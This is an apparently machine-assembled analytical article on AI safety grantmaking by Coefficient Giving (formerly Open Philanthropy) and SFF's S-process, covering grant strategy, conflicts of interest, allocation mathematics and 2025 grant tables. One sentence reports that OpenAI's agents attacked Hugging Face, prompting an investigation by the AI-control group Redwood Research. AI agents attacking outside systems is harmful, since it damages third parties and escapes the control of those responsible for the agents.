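Other funders can also support projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down. The recruiting post expresses pessimism about some of SFF's grantees, based on specific information, and raises the possibility that SFF's evaluators would have chosen different groups with more time and context. A commenter replied that it would help if Coefficient Giving told SFF which applications it had doubts about and which it hadn't got round to.

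### Open calls and grants that staff seek out

AI proposals reach the investigators by three routes. Some come from applicants, often through an open call. Others are renewals, where the investigators pay special attention to helping the best-performing grantees grow. The rest start with the staff, who identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder and help set up the organisation.

Coefficient Giving has been shifting effort to this last route because it saw important gaps that had attracted no good applications. Staff wanted projects such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors and better technology for verifying agreements on AI. Coefficient Giving closed the governance call partly to free up staff for this work, even though finding a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application.

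The change affects which strategies get money. With an open call, applicants can at least argue for their strategy even if no grantmaker shares their view of AI, and the governance call said that many strong applicants would probably disagree with most of the staff. When staff write the list of gaps themselves, they are unlikely to include a strategy none of them believes in.

### Lab engagement and the OpenAI grant

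The best-documented case of lab engagement is Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) gives the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

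Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought a few organisations leading AI research would shape how everyone else dealt with the risks, because they could employ safety researchers, make the subject respectable and influence policy once transformative AI looked close. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, but it saw the difference between its starting assumptions and OpenAI's as a reason to talk more.

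In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). That was an eighth of what OpenAI received, although MIRI was then a research group and had not yet begun to campaign for a halt. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the size of the OpenAI grant. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It considered plans for more than ten years ahead unreliable, so it preferred a partnership that would help it respond to many situations and help build the field, rather than backing one line of research. It was also often reluctant to provide too large a share of a grantee's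 budget, but this was less of a concern with OpenAI, which had plenty of other money. That reluctance tends to favour AI companies over their critics, who seldom have other rich backers.

Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that it gave OpenAI an endorsement more than money, because a funder known for worrying about AI had publicly become its supporter. If he was right, the grant had drawbacks beyond the money spent, including making it harder to persuade the public that OpenAI was dangerous.

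In its published reasons for supporting OpenAI, Open Philanthropy did not estimate whether its support might speed up the technology it was worried about. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it sped up AI progress, and he agrees that faster progress, all else equal, leaves less time to prepare.

In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant argued that critics wrongly assume OpenAI might not have existed without it. The defender said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, though it is hard to show what any one board member changed. A commenter on the recruiting post called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for a public account of what went wrong.

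The defence is convincing about the money, since OpenAI had other sources of revenue and the write-up says the case for the grant did not rest on the cash. But the case then depends almost entirely on the board seat, and there is little evidence of the seat's value. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. "He encouraged them to think about safety" is a weak answer to that question, even if it is true.

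Coefficient Giving can still fund projects at for-profit companies when they serve a charitable purpose, but its best-known recent engagement with a lab is through an independent group, Redwood Research. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood, which gave Coefficient Giving a grantee inside the investigation without having paid OpenAI or joined its board. OpenAI may still gain some credit for inviting outsiders, but the investigators can publish findings that embarrass it.

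### Technical research and the tilt towards evaluations

Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024 heavily favored evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, including harmful things. An outside count of its public database, made with two months of the year left, found $28 million in technical grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding those, technical funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The person who did the count worried that the field would know exactly when dangerous systems had arrived but have no way to make them safe.

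Much of the tilt came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that the count left out grants the organization had approved but not yet listed, which made 2024 look worse than it was compared with earlier years. The grantmaker also defended evaluations, and argued that clear evidence of what a model can do and how fast that is changing may persuade people to pay for safeguards.

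Evaluations suit a funder that is unsure which strategy is right. A company can use the results to decide when it needs stronger protections, and a campaigner can use the same results to argue that the company should stop. But evaluations help only if companies or governments act on the results. A proof about how to align a system would be useful even if everyone ignored the warnings, as long as the builders adopted it.

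Staff shortages held back the rest of the technical work. Peter Favaloro, who made such grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with critics that a lack of grantmakers had restricted the grants too much for a year or two. He also said his team found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start when it looked for opportunities it was missing. Both limits make the 2024 figures a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund.

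### The largest grants of 2026

The large grants Coefficient Giving has announced in 2026 go mostly to research. The table lists the four AI grants whose amounts appear in its update on the year, sorted by the activity that seems to receive most of the money.

| Grantee | Sum | What it pays for | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment theory and experiments | Technical research |
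| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Research on AI control and related subjects | Technical research, with some lab engagement |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Public data on AI progress, benchmarks and economics | Policy work |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to begin with | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety | Technical research |

Redwood specialises in AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Epoch AI doesn't fit the categories well. It tracks how fast AI is advancing and doesn't recommend any particular law, but its figures are most useful to people who make decisions about AI.

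The four grants total at least $308 million, with about 78% for technical research and 22% for policy work. These shares depend a good deal on how the grants are classified. Counting Redwood as lab engagement would lower the technical research share to 55%. Under either classification, none of the four grants went to a pure advocacy group.

The four grants are also a small and unrepresentative sample. They total less than a third of the $1 billion the organisation expects to commit, and it chose them to show its growing ambition. Alignment researchers need expensive computing power and salaries that compete with those at AI companies, so a research group can use sums that a campaign could hardly spend. A strategy's share of the money is therefore a poor measure of how much the staff believe in it.

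A fuller count from the public database would still omit non-public grants. Manifund used the database to estimate Coefficient Giving's AI grants and noted that the total of the non-public ones is unknown. Counting only the grants filed under AI would also miss relevant grants filed elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the entry for a 2025 grant of about $1.04 million to a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, which the database files under capacity building.

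### Policy research and advocacy

The organisation's AI governance call included work on government policy, law, international agreements and rules that AI companies could adopt voluntarily or have imposed on them. Researchers could use a grant to design safety commitments for companies that keep building AI, or to work out how countries might verify compliance with a treaty. The call therefore covered ideas that supporters of rival strategies could use.

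Coefficient Giving was narrower about methods. For research projects, it preferred applicants with a record of good research who worked with an established institution, such as a think tank or an academic lab. It also offered money for fellowships, mentorship and courses that prepare people for jobs in government and industry. New grantees would typically get $200,000 to $2 million a year at first. A separate programme for capacity building, described in UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, has made grants averaging around $300,000 and is open to media and communication projects with a specific educational goal.

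Coefficient Giving does not rule out advocacy. Its funding partners can legally support lobbying, and the recruiting post lists strategic communications among the areas where the funder wants new strategy work. The post also proposes projects to "build and advocate" better ways of monitoring the written reasoning of AI systems. A public scorecard, if one is produced, would pressure companies much as a campaign does.

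Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which pressed officials in Washington for ambitious laws against catastrophic AI risks and closed in 2025. CAIP blamed its closure on hiring mistakes and on funders who set the standard for advocacy too high.

Staff may refuse a grant without thinking the work harmful. The recruiting post gives several other reasons why a good group may lack money: the group wants a wider range of donors, an additional dollar to it would fall below the funding bar, it received a grant recently, or nobody has had time to look at it again. An outsider who sees only that an advocacy group is short of funds can't tell which of these reasons applies, or whether a grantmaker judged that the group would do harm.

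### The advocates' complaint

The most detailed criticism of this policy funding is *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts by the former head of CAIP. The author estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks advocates should outnumber researchers. The author argues that researchers have produced plenty of good proposals, but that few people draft them as laws or take them to legislators. The series lists eleven such "orphaned" policies.

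The author suspects that grantmakers prefer research because they have research backgrounds. To test this, the author reviewed the public biographies of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy and four other funders, including SFF. One person clearly had expertise in political advocacy. The author counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with slight experience as 0.15 of an expert each, for the equivalent of five advocacy experts (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). The same method gave the equivalent of 19 researchers, nearly four times as many.

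The shortage of political experience seems real, since no reasonable change to the weights would turn one clear expert into many. The case that it reflects bias is weaker, because funders who had concluded for good reasons that research mattered more would also have hired researchers. The census combines five funders, so it doesn't give a ratio for Open Philanthropy.

The three-to-one ratio has a similar problem. Diminishing returns suggest that one more advocate would add more than one more researcher if the two kinds of work were equally valuable to begin with. A grantmaker who thinks a clumsy campaign can turn politicians against AI safety would not accept that assumption. The author had also lost an organisation to a lack of funding, so there is reason to treat the conclusions, though not the arithmetic, with caution.

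A further complaint is that CAIP never learned how many meetings with officials or changes to bills a funder expected for $2 million. The author had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored every application against a published list of points. The later governance call partly addressed this complaint by publishing criteria, but it didn't give their weights, so applicants still couldn't tell how much a change to a bill counted compared with a well-cited report. This matters more for advocates than for researchers, because advocates' results depend on politicians and are harder to judge from a document.

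The author sent drafts to all five funders before publication. Several corrected errors, but according to the author none explained how it could judge political projects without political experts on its staff. One grant manager replied that such public complaints make it harder to recruit these experts. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, which the author welcomed but called too little, too late, and Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. These hires partly address the criticism about expertise, but not the question of how much of the money should go to advocacy.

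### Conflicts of interest

A funder that relies on the judgement of a few well-connected specialists is also exposed to the influence of their friendships and loyalties. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the clearest example. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also wrote that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising partners largely because of its technical advisers' views, but did not specify which advisers.

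Open Philanthropy consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before it made the grant, and it chose to disclose the relationships. Outsiders can therefore give its reasoning less weight, but they can't know what an investigator without those ties would have decided.

The ties between the funder and the companies outlasted the grant. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy.

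Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires investigators to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might affect their grants, including partners, close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can have them disclose a conflict to the grant's approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or step aside. The organisation generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, so an arrangement like Karnofsky's at OpenAI would now go against its advice. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The published summary gives no rule for grants that could affect a donor's investments, such as the one Moskovitz made in Anthropic.

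Recusal also cannot do much about shared opinions. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its approach could leave decisions to an insulated group of people who reinforced each other's views. The former head of CAIP thinks this has happened, because grantmakers and researchers know each other socially while lobbyists remain outsiders. Coefficient Giving responds that such connections give its staff useful information and context. This is true, and it makes the problem hard to remove, because an investigator with no friends in AI safety would have nothing to declare but would know much less about whom to fund.

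## How the S-process turns evaluators' judgements into grants

In the S-process, which SFF uses to recommend grants, one supporter can be enough for a grant, whereas a typical Coefficient Giving grant needs the support of both the grantmaker who investigated it and one colleague. Each SFF Recommender estimates how much good the organisations that apply would do with more money. Software then calculates which grants would result if the donor let each Recommender direct a share of the budget.

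The "S" stands for "simulation". The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the process with Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It lets a donor who trusts several people see what each would do with his money before he decides how much of it each should control.

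### Getting into a round

Applications go first to Speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) adviser and have budgets for quick grants. SFF's 2026 rules guarantee consideration only to applicants who receive one of these speculation grants within two weeks of the deadline. A Recommender can add an application without one, but over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

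Speculation grants began as a faster option for applicants who couldn't wait the six to eight months a round takes. They still work as an advance. If a group gets $40,000 from a Speculator and the round later recommends $200,000, the group receives another $160,000. If the round recommends less than the advance, the group keeps the advance. In 2025, ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, kept a $40,000 advance when the round recommended $30,000.

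The entry rule already favours projects with one enthusiastic supporter, because any Speculator can let an application in and a Speculator who thinks it harmful cannot keep it out. But an applicant whom no Speculator likes will rarely reach the Recommenders, and Tallinn or his advisers chose all the Speculators.

### What a Recommender draws

Mowshowitz, who has served as a Recommender four times, described his first round, in 2021. Tallinn chose six people partly for the variety of their views and partly at random, mixing newcomers with people who had served before. They declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on each one. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it.

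For each application, a Recommender draws a marginal value function, the same kind of curve that Lightcone Commons uses. In 2021 the software had three controls for it: the value of the first dollar, the total beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. The default was a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *a* and money stops being useful at *c*, the value of the next dollar after *x* dollars is

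v(x) = a(1 − x/c).

A Recommender who stops funding once the next dollar is worth less than some cut-off *m* will therefore want the group to have

x = c(1 − m/a).

The 2021 group also drew a curve for an imaginary applicant called "hold". Money that went to "hold" returned to the donors for future rounds, so Recommenders could indicate that none of the remaining options was good enough.

The numbers have no fixed unit. Only the comparison between applicants matters, so a Recommender who multiplied all their curves by ten would direct the same grants. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates of impact should often differ by orders of magnitude, but the Recommenders in his round mostly ranked the applicants, and none entered numbers that far apart.

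### From discussion to a final list

The Recommenders meet several times to compare their curves. The software shows them where they disagree most, and they choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for any number of topics. They then change their curves if somebody has persuaded them, and run the simulation again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) fixes the Recommenders' inputs at the end of the last meeting.

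Tallinn also draws curves, but for the Recommenders. For example, he might expect the first million dollars directed by one Recommender to do the most good, but that Recommender's third million to do less than another's first. In 2021, the Recommender with the largest share directed about twice as much money as the one with the smallest.

The simulation turns both sets of curves into grants. Each Recommender takes automated turns, each worth $1,000 in 2021. The money goes to whichever applicant is highest on that Recommender's curves, given what the applicant has already received. The turns continue until the Recommenders' shares run out. Recommenders don't know beforehand how large their shares will be, so they need curves that make sense for a range of budgets.

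The software can also show which grants a larger budget would fund. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff simulated an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million to help other donors. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would get $220,000 of the $5 million and $1.21 million of the $15 million. Work hosted by the biosecurity group SecureBio would get $780,000 of the $5 million but only $950,000 of the $15 million. The Recommenders thought SecureBio urgently needed a certain amount but had little use for more, while METR could make good use of much more money.

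At the end, Tallinn can adjust the amounts, decline to pay, or fund something the process did not recommend. In 2023, for example, he gave $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round had finished. The round recommended $223,000 for the group.

### Champions' choices and consensus choices

The turn-taking rule has a large effect on which grants get made. For example, two Recommenders might each direct $100,000. The first wants to fund only a campaign for a pause in AI development and a group that runs evaluations. She values the first dollar to the campaign at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. For evaluations, the value starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $150,000. The second Recommender sees no value in the campaign. He values a lab engagement project the same way she values the campaign, and he agrees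 with her about evaluations.

Let *p*, *l* and *e* be what the campaign, the lab project and the evaluators receive, in thousands of dollars. When her money runs out, her last dollar should be worth the same amount, *m*, in both of the places she funds:

10 − 0.05p = m and 6 − 0.04e = m.

This gives p = 200 − 20m and e = 150 − 25m. His curves mirror hers, so l = p. The three sums add up to 200, so

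2(200 − 20m) + (150 − 25m) = 200,

and m is about 5.38. The campaign and the lab project get about $92,000 each, and evaluations get about $15,000.

Now suppose the donor averages the two sets of curves first and spends the whole $200,000 accordingly. Her 10 and his 0 average to 5, so each contested project has the curve 5 − 0.025x, while the curve for evaluations stays as it was. The contested projects then get p = l = 200 − 40m, and

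2(200 − 40m) + (150 − 25m) = 200,

so m is about 3.33, and all three projects get about $67,000.

Compared with averaging, turn-taking therefore favours projects that one person loves over projects that everybody quite likes. In this example both Recommenders would prefer averaging. Adding up the value of every dollar along their own curves, each counts 798 units of good under turn-taking and 867 under averaging. Both see value in funding evaluations, but under turn-taking each weighs it only against their own favourite and ignores what it is worth to the other.

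Turn-taking also rewards dishonesty. If she pretended to see no value in evaluations, he would still give them about $11,000, the campaign would get all of her $100,000, and her total would rise from 798 to 814. If they both pretended, evaluations would get nothing and each of their totals would be only 750. Mowshowitz noticed this incentive in 2021. When several Recommenders liked the same applicant, whoever ranked it highest tended to pay for it and had less left for other favourites. He thought everyone had tried to be honest anyway, partly because Tallinn would be unlikely to invite a manipulator back.

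Averaging is more vulnerable to exaggeration than turn-taking. If she multiplied all her numbers by ten before the averaging, the campaign would get about $130,000, evaluations $70,000 and the lab project nothing. Under turn-taking, the same change would have no effect. An averaging rule therefore needs a way to put everyone's numbers on the same scale.

The better argument for turn-taking is that unusual projects seldom please a majority. Suppose a project has an independent 30% chance of convincing each of six Recommenders. It has an 88% chance of convincing at least one, but only a 7% chance of convincing four or more. SFF says it designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one Recommender. This is a sensible aim for a donor who thinks the best opportunities look strange at first, provided that bad projects mostly waste money rather than do damage.

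### The Synthetic Mean Recommender and the tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now combines the two methods. Its Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated participant whose curves are an average of everyone else's, weighted to give each person equal influence. SFF reported that this simulated participant accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the 2025 round, or about a tenth.

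Allocating a tenth of the money by the averaged curves may change the outcome less than one would expect. Suppose the donor in the example allocates $20,000 this way and gives each of the two Recommenders $90,000 to allocate. Under the averaged curves, the whole $20,000 goes to evaluations. The two Recommenders then value another dollar there at 5.2 and even the last dollar to their own favourites at 5.5, so they stop funding evaluations. The table compares the three arrangements, with grants in thousands of dollars.

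| Who directs the money | Pause campaign | Lab project | Evaluations | Good done, on either Recommender's own curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two Recommenders | 92 | 92 | 15 | 798 |
| The two Recommenders, with a tenth for the average | 90 | 90 | 20 | 810 |
| The average alone | 67 | 67 | 67 | 867 |

SFF also divides its Recommenders into tracks, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. This arrangement goes back at least to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Freedom Track Recommenders look for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, while Fairness Track Recommenders look for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. An organisation's total is the sum of its allocations from the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

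These tracks separate the money much less than Open Philanthropy's buckets do. Applicants can flag their proposals for a specialised track, but any Recommender may fund any eligible application. In 2025, Recommenders funded applications outside their own tracks so often that SFF called the distinctions less meaningful. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million, but it recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the $14.97 million from the Main Track's six people. Only $1.11 million of the round's money went to applications aimed at freedom alone, and another $10.71 million to those aimed at both freedom and fairness. The Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than expected.

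Per person, that comes to about $4.7 million for Freedom, $2.5 million for Main and $0.6 million for Fairness. The announced track budgets clearly did not bind Tallinn. His curves for deferring to each Recommender have more influence on the final amounts. The arrangement brings in people with different concerns but doesn't guarantee a fixed share of the money for each concern.

SFF's 2026 theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are closer to separate buckets of money. Each has an estimated $2–4 million, all from Tallinn, and its own Recommenders, who see only that theme's applications.

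### When a Recommender thinks a grant is harmful

Under the turn-taking rule, judging a project harmful has the same effect on its funding as judging it useless. If one Recommender thinks a campaign will make governments hostile to AI safety and another thinks it will achieve nothing, both give it no money, but neither opinion reduces what the campaign's supporter can give it.

In the worked example, suppose each Recommender thinks that every thousand dollars for the other's favourite does 4 units of damage. Turn-taking produces the same grants as before, but each Recommender now counts only 428 units of good instead of 798, because the other's $92,000 does 369 units of harm. If the donor averaged the curves with the harm included, the contested projects would get about $48,000 each and evaluations $105,000, and each Recommender would count 638 units. At 10 units of damage, averaging would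 give the two contested projects nothing and evaluations all the $150,000 they can use, leaving $50,000 unspent.

Mowshowitz raised this worry in 2021, calling it the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, even if the rest are right to object. If each of six Recommenders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 47%. With twelve, it is 72%. Discussion should lower these figures, since the others can explain what they think is wrong, but a larger panel is still more likely to include someone who is mistakenly enthusiastic.

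The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has changed how Recommenders can object. An AI-generated abstract of its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* mentions veto power, but not who held it or how it worked. When Mowshowitz joined in 2021, a single objection could keep a grant off the public list but could not stop the payment. He would have felt obliged to object to one organisation, because silence would have looked like approval. The Recommenders unanimously agreed to give up this power so that the list could be complete without implying that they all endorsed every grant. They could still issue an ultimatum as a last resort, but nobody did.

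The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since replaced hidden grants with public dissent. It was marking some grants as controversial by the time of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. It now puts an asterisk beside a recommendation for each Recommender who wants to publicly disown it, with a limit of two. No recommendations had asterisks in the second half of 2023. In 2025, two of more than 80 listed recommendations had them, and one of those had two.

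An asterisk warns other donors but does not change the amount. A Recommender who objects to a grant relies mainly on persuading the others, which can be very effective. Mowshowitz wrote that several organisations in his round lost interested supporters after others called the work harmful. Tallinn can also give less money to the supporter's recommendations or refuse the grant himself. Otherwise, a grant that one Recommender loves goes ahead even if another thinks it is dangerous.

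Mowshowitz proposed letting Recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. These would not by themselves change what the simulation does on anyone's turn, since a Recommender spends nothing on a project they value below zero, however far below. But they would show a project's supporter how strongly others objected, and each person could decide how much weight to give the objection. He also suggested first funding whatever most Recommenders would have funded on their own, so that nobody could gain by waiting for someone else to pay. SFF's 2025 announcement mentions the asterisks and the averaging but not negative values.

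If the average included harm, SFF would still face a difficult choice about how negative a number Recommenders could enter. Without a limit, one Recommender could veto any project by entering a large enough negative number. If SFF set a limit, it would have to decide how much the harm one person feared should count against the benefit another hoped for. Mowshowitz looked for a mathematical solution but concluded that every version gave people strong reasons to misreport their views.

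The discussions also tend to overlook the harm a grant might do through its effect on everybody else. In 2021 the Recommenders mostly asked whether an organisation would do damage with the money. They gave less thought to whether, for example, other applicants might learn from a grant that impressive-looking but worthless work brings in money. A campaign that made another grantee lose its access to an AI company would be another example of this neglected harm.

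### What applicants learn to do

An applicant who understands the curves has a good reason to ask for a lot of money. Suppose a group can use $200,000 well, and a Recommender values its first dollar at 8 and stops funding when the value of another dollar falls to 4. The default curve gives a grant of x = c(1 − m/a), where c is the amount at which the Recommender thinks money stops being useful, m is the cutoff and a is the value of the first dollar. If the Recommender sets c at $200,000, the group gets $100,000. Persuading the Recommender that it could use $400,000 would raise the grant to $200,000, while persuading them that its first dollar is worth 16 would raise it only to $150,000.

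Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they had not corrected enough. He also worried that groups would feel they had to spend whatever they received, since unspent money makes the next request harder to justify. A small organisation with a finished project would then have more reason to expand than to close.

According to Mowshowitz, applicants in 2021 also had a better chance if they had an easily explained route to impact, a record of completed projects, friends among the evaluators and no obvious way to do harm. Most of the round's $9.6 million went to organisations that explicitly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. SFF was not part of the movement, and Mowshowitz did not consider himself a member, but most of the other Recommenders thought in its terms and knew its organisations.

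These habits work against the purpose of the algorithm. Turn-taking lets one person fund a bold project that the others would reject, but someone with little time tends to fund familiar groups that seem unlikely to embarrass anyone. In 2021 money was plentiful enough that evaluation was mostly pass or fail, and any one Recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. By 2026 this had reversed, and Mowshowitz would happily have given his choices far more than the round had available.

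### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The nominal workload for a Recommender is 30 hours. In 2026, more than 200 applications remained after the Speculators made their choices, which would allow about nine minutes per application even if meetings took no time. SFF requires Recommenders to skim every application with a speculation grant, but not to evaluate each one fully.

Mowshowitz has always spent more than the nominal time, sometimes several times as much. In 2026 he already knew the process and many of the applicants, and he kept extensive notes, but he still could not keep track of all the proposals. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load, and that having to handle each application several times in small steps made the problem worse. He also accepted the specific criticisms in a post by someone he calls Zack. He still had a favourable opinion of the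 S-process overall.

Lack of time was a problem in 2021 too. Recommenders investigated only some applicants, often with one person spending a few hours, and some six- or seven-figure grants had little research behind them. SFF has since added AI tools, including one that suggests improvements to a Recommender's notes using a checklist of seven features that past readers found useful. Mowshowitz found the new tools a real help and thought many easy improvements remained.

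Giving evaluators too many applications weakens the main protection against harmful grants. If an objector can stop a grant only by persuading its supporter, someone has to notice the danger, raise it and get it discussed when there are many other grants to cover. With 200 applications, a doubtful project may be funded because the person who would have objected spent only nine minutes reading its application.

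### Lightcone Commons

Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a platform that opens the method to other donors who give away at least $100,000 a year, with a funding round every three months. He expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed as much, and Dustin Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million. Applications closed on August 23, 2026, and recommendations are due around October 23.

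Each evaluator writes a *funding order*, which sets out where the money should go first, when a second project becomes equally attractive, and so on until the money runs out. Funders write similar orders, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might follow one evaluator's advice for the first million dollars, divide the next million between two evaluators, and also give directly to a favourite charity.

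When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. Suppose one funder is giving away $10 million and wants a project to have $100,000, while another is giving away $5 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so they pay about $67,000 and $83,000. For two funders with the curves and budgets from the earlier example, this rule gives the same $92,000, $92,000 and $15,000, and they split the cost of evaluations equally.

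The rule partly solves the problem of donors each waiting for the other to pay. But the larger funder could still save $67,000 by pretending not to care about the project, because the smaller one wants it to have $150,000 anyway. Mowshowitz argued that such tricks are possible but obvious to everyone else. By default, the other participants can see evaluators' funding orders, which makes it easier to notice when someone's list doesn't match their stated opinions.

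Habryka also dropped several features of SFF's rounds. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to compete, there are no special tracks, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about, as Mowshowitz plans to do. Funders can still match the speed of speculation grants by giving chosen people budgets for immediate grants. The next round repays those budgets if it funds the same projects.

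Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $3 million earns $60,000, which may pay for much more careful work than SFF's nominal 30 hours. The fee also gives evaluators a reason to seek funders' favor and to recommend spending rather than waiting. An evaluator who spends a week showing that a project would do harm earns nothing directly for it, though funders may trust them with more money later.

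Lightcone Commons gives funders and evaluators no way to block each other's grants. A funder who thinks another's grant is dangerous can argue against it in front of everyone on the platform and refuse to pay for any part of it. Habryka wants people with strongly opposed worldviews to criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of whatever they agree on. His non-profit may refuse to process a payment, but a funder can then send the money directly.

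## What the S-process funded and where its evaluators differed

The S-process is unusually well documented. For its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much each track of Recommenders directed to every recipient. The list has 88 grants totaling $34.33 million. About 120 applications reached the Recommenders, according to a staff reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by one of the 2026 Recommenders. Nearly three-quarters of those applications therefore received some funding.

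According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an independent count, 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

### The larger grants

Eight grants of more than $1 million accounted for a third of the money. The table shows those eight and three smaller ones for comparison, in thousands of dollars. The classification by kind of work is rough, and some rows don't add up exactly because of SFF's rounding.

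| Recipient | Kind of work | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Policy work, mostly forecasts | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| AI Policy Institute | Advocacy | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| MIRI | Advocacy | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | Biosecurity | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Online forum and venue for the field | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 1,311 |
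| Palisade Research | Technical research and public communication | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy work | 274 | 749 | 0 | 0 | 1,022 |
| PIBBSS | Technical research | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR.AI | Technical research | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Policy work | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| METR | Technical research, some lab engagement | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
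| All 88 grants | | 14,970 | 13,990 | 1,800 | 3,580 | 34,330 |

MIRI and FAR.AI are the clearest example of grantees with opposed premises. FAR.AI tries to make systems built with current methods safer, which MIRI thinks cannot work for superintelligence. The Freedom Track itself funded both approaches, supporting MIRI and giving $195,000 to Timaeus, which studies how training shapes the inner workings of neural networks.

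Some technical research is compatible with MIRI's premise. The Eisenstat Research Program, which works on the mathematical theory of agents, was due to receive $593,000, half of it through MIRI. This kind of research is slow, and a halt would give it more time.

MIRI and the Foundation for American Innovation have opposed aims. The foundation, a think tank on the American right that generally wants faster technological progress, received $777,000, split fairly evenly between the Main and Freedom Tracks. A Recommender who doesn't share its general outlook might still support it as a way to reach Republicans.

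Lab engagement hardly appears in the table. METR comes closest, because it tests AI systems partly with the cooperation of the companies that build them. AI Lab Watch, which received $371,000, judges the companies' safety practices from outside. The 2025 round is therefore little evidence of how the S-process would handle a direct conflict between a campaign against an AI company and a partnership with it.

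### Who the evaluators were

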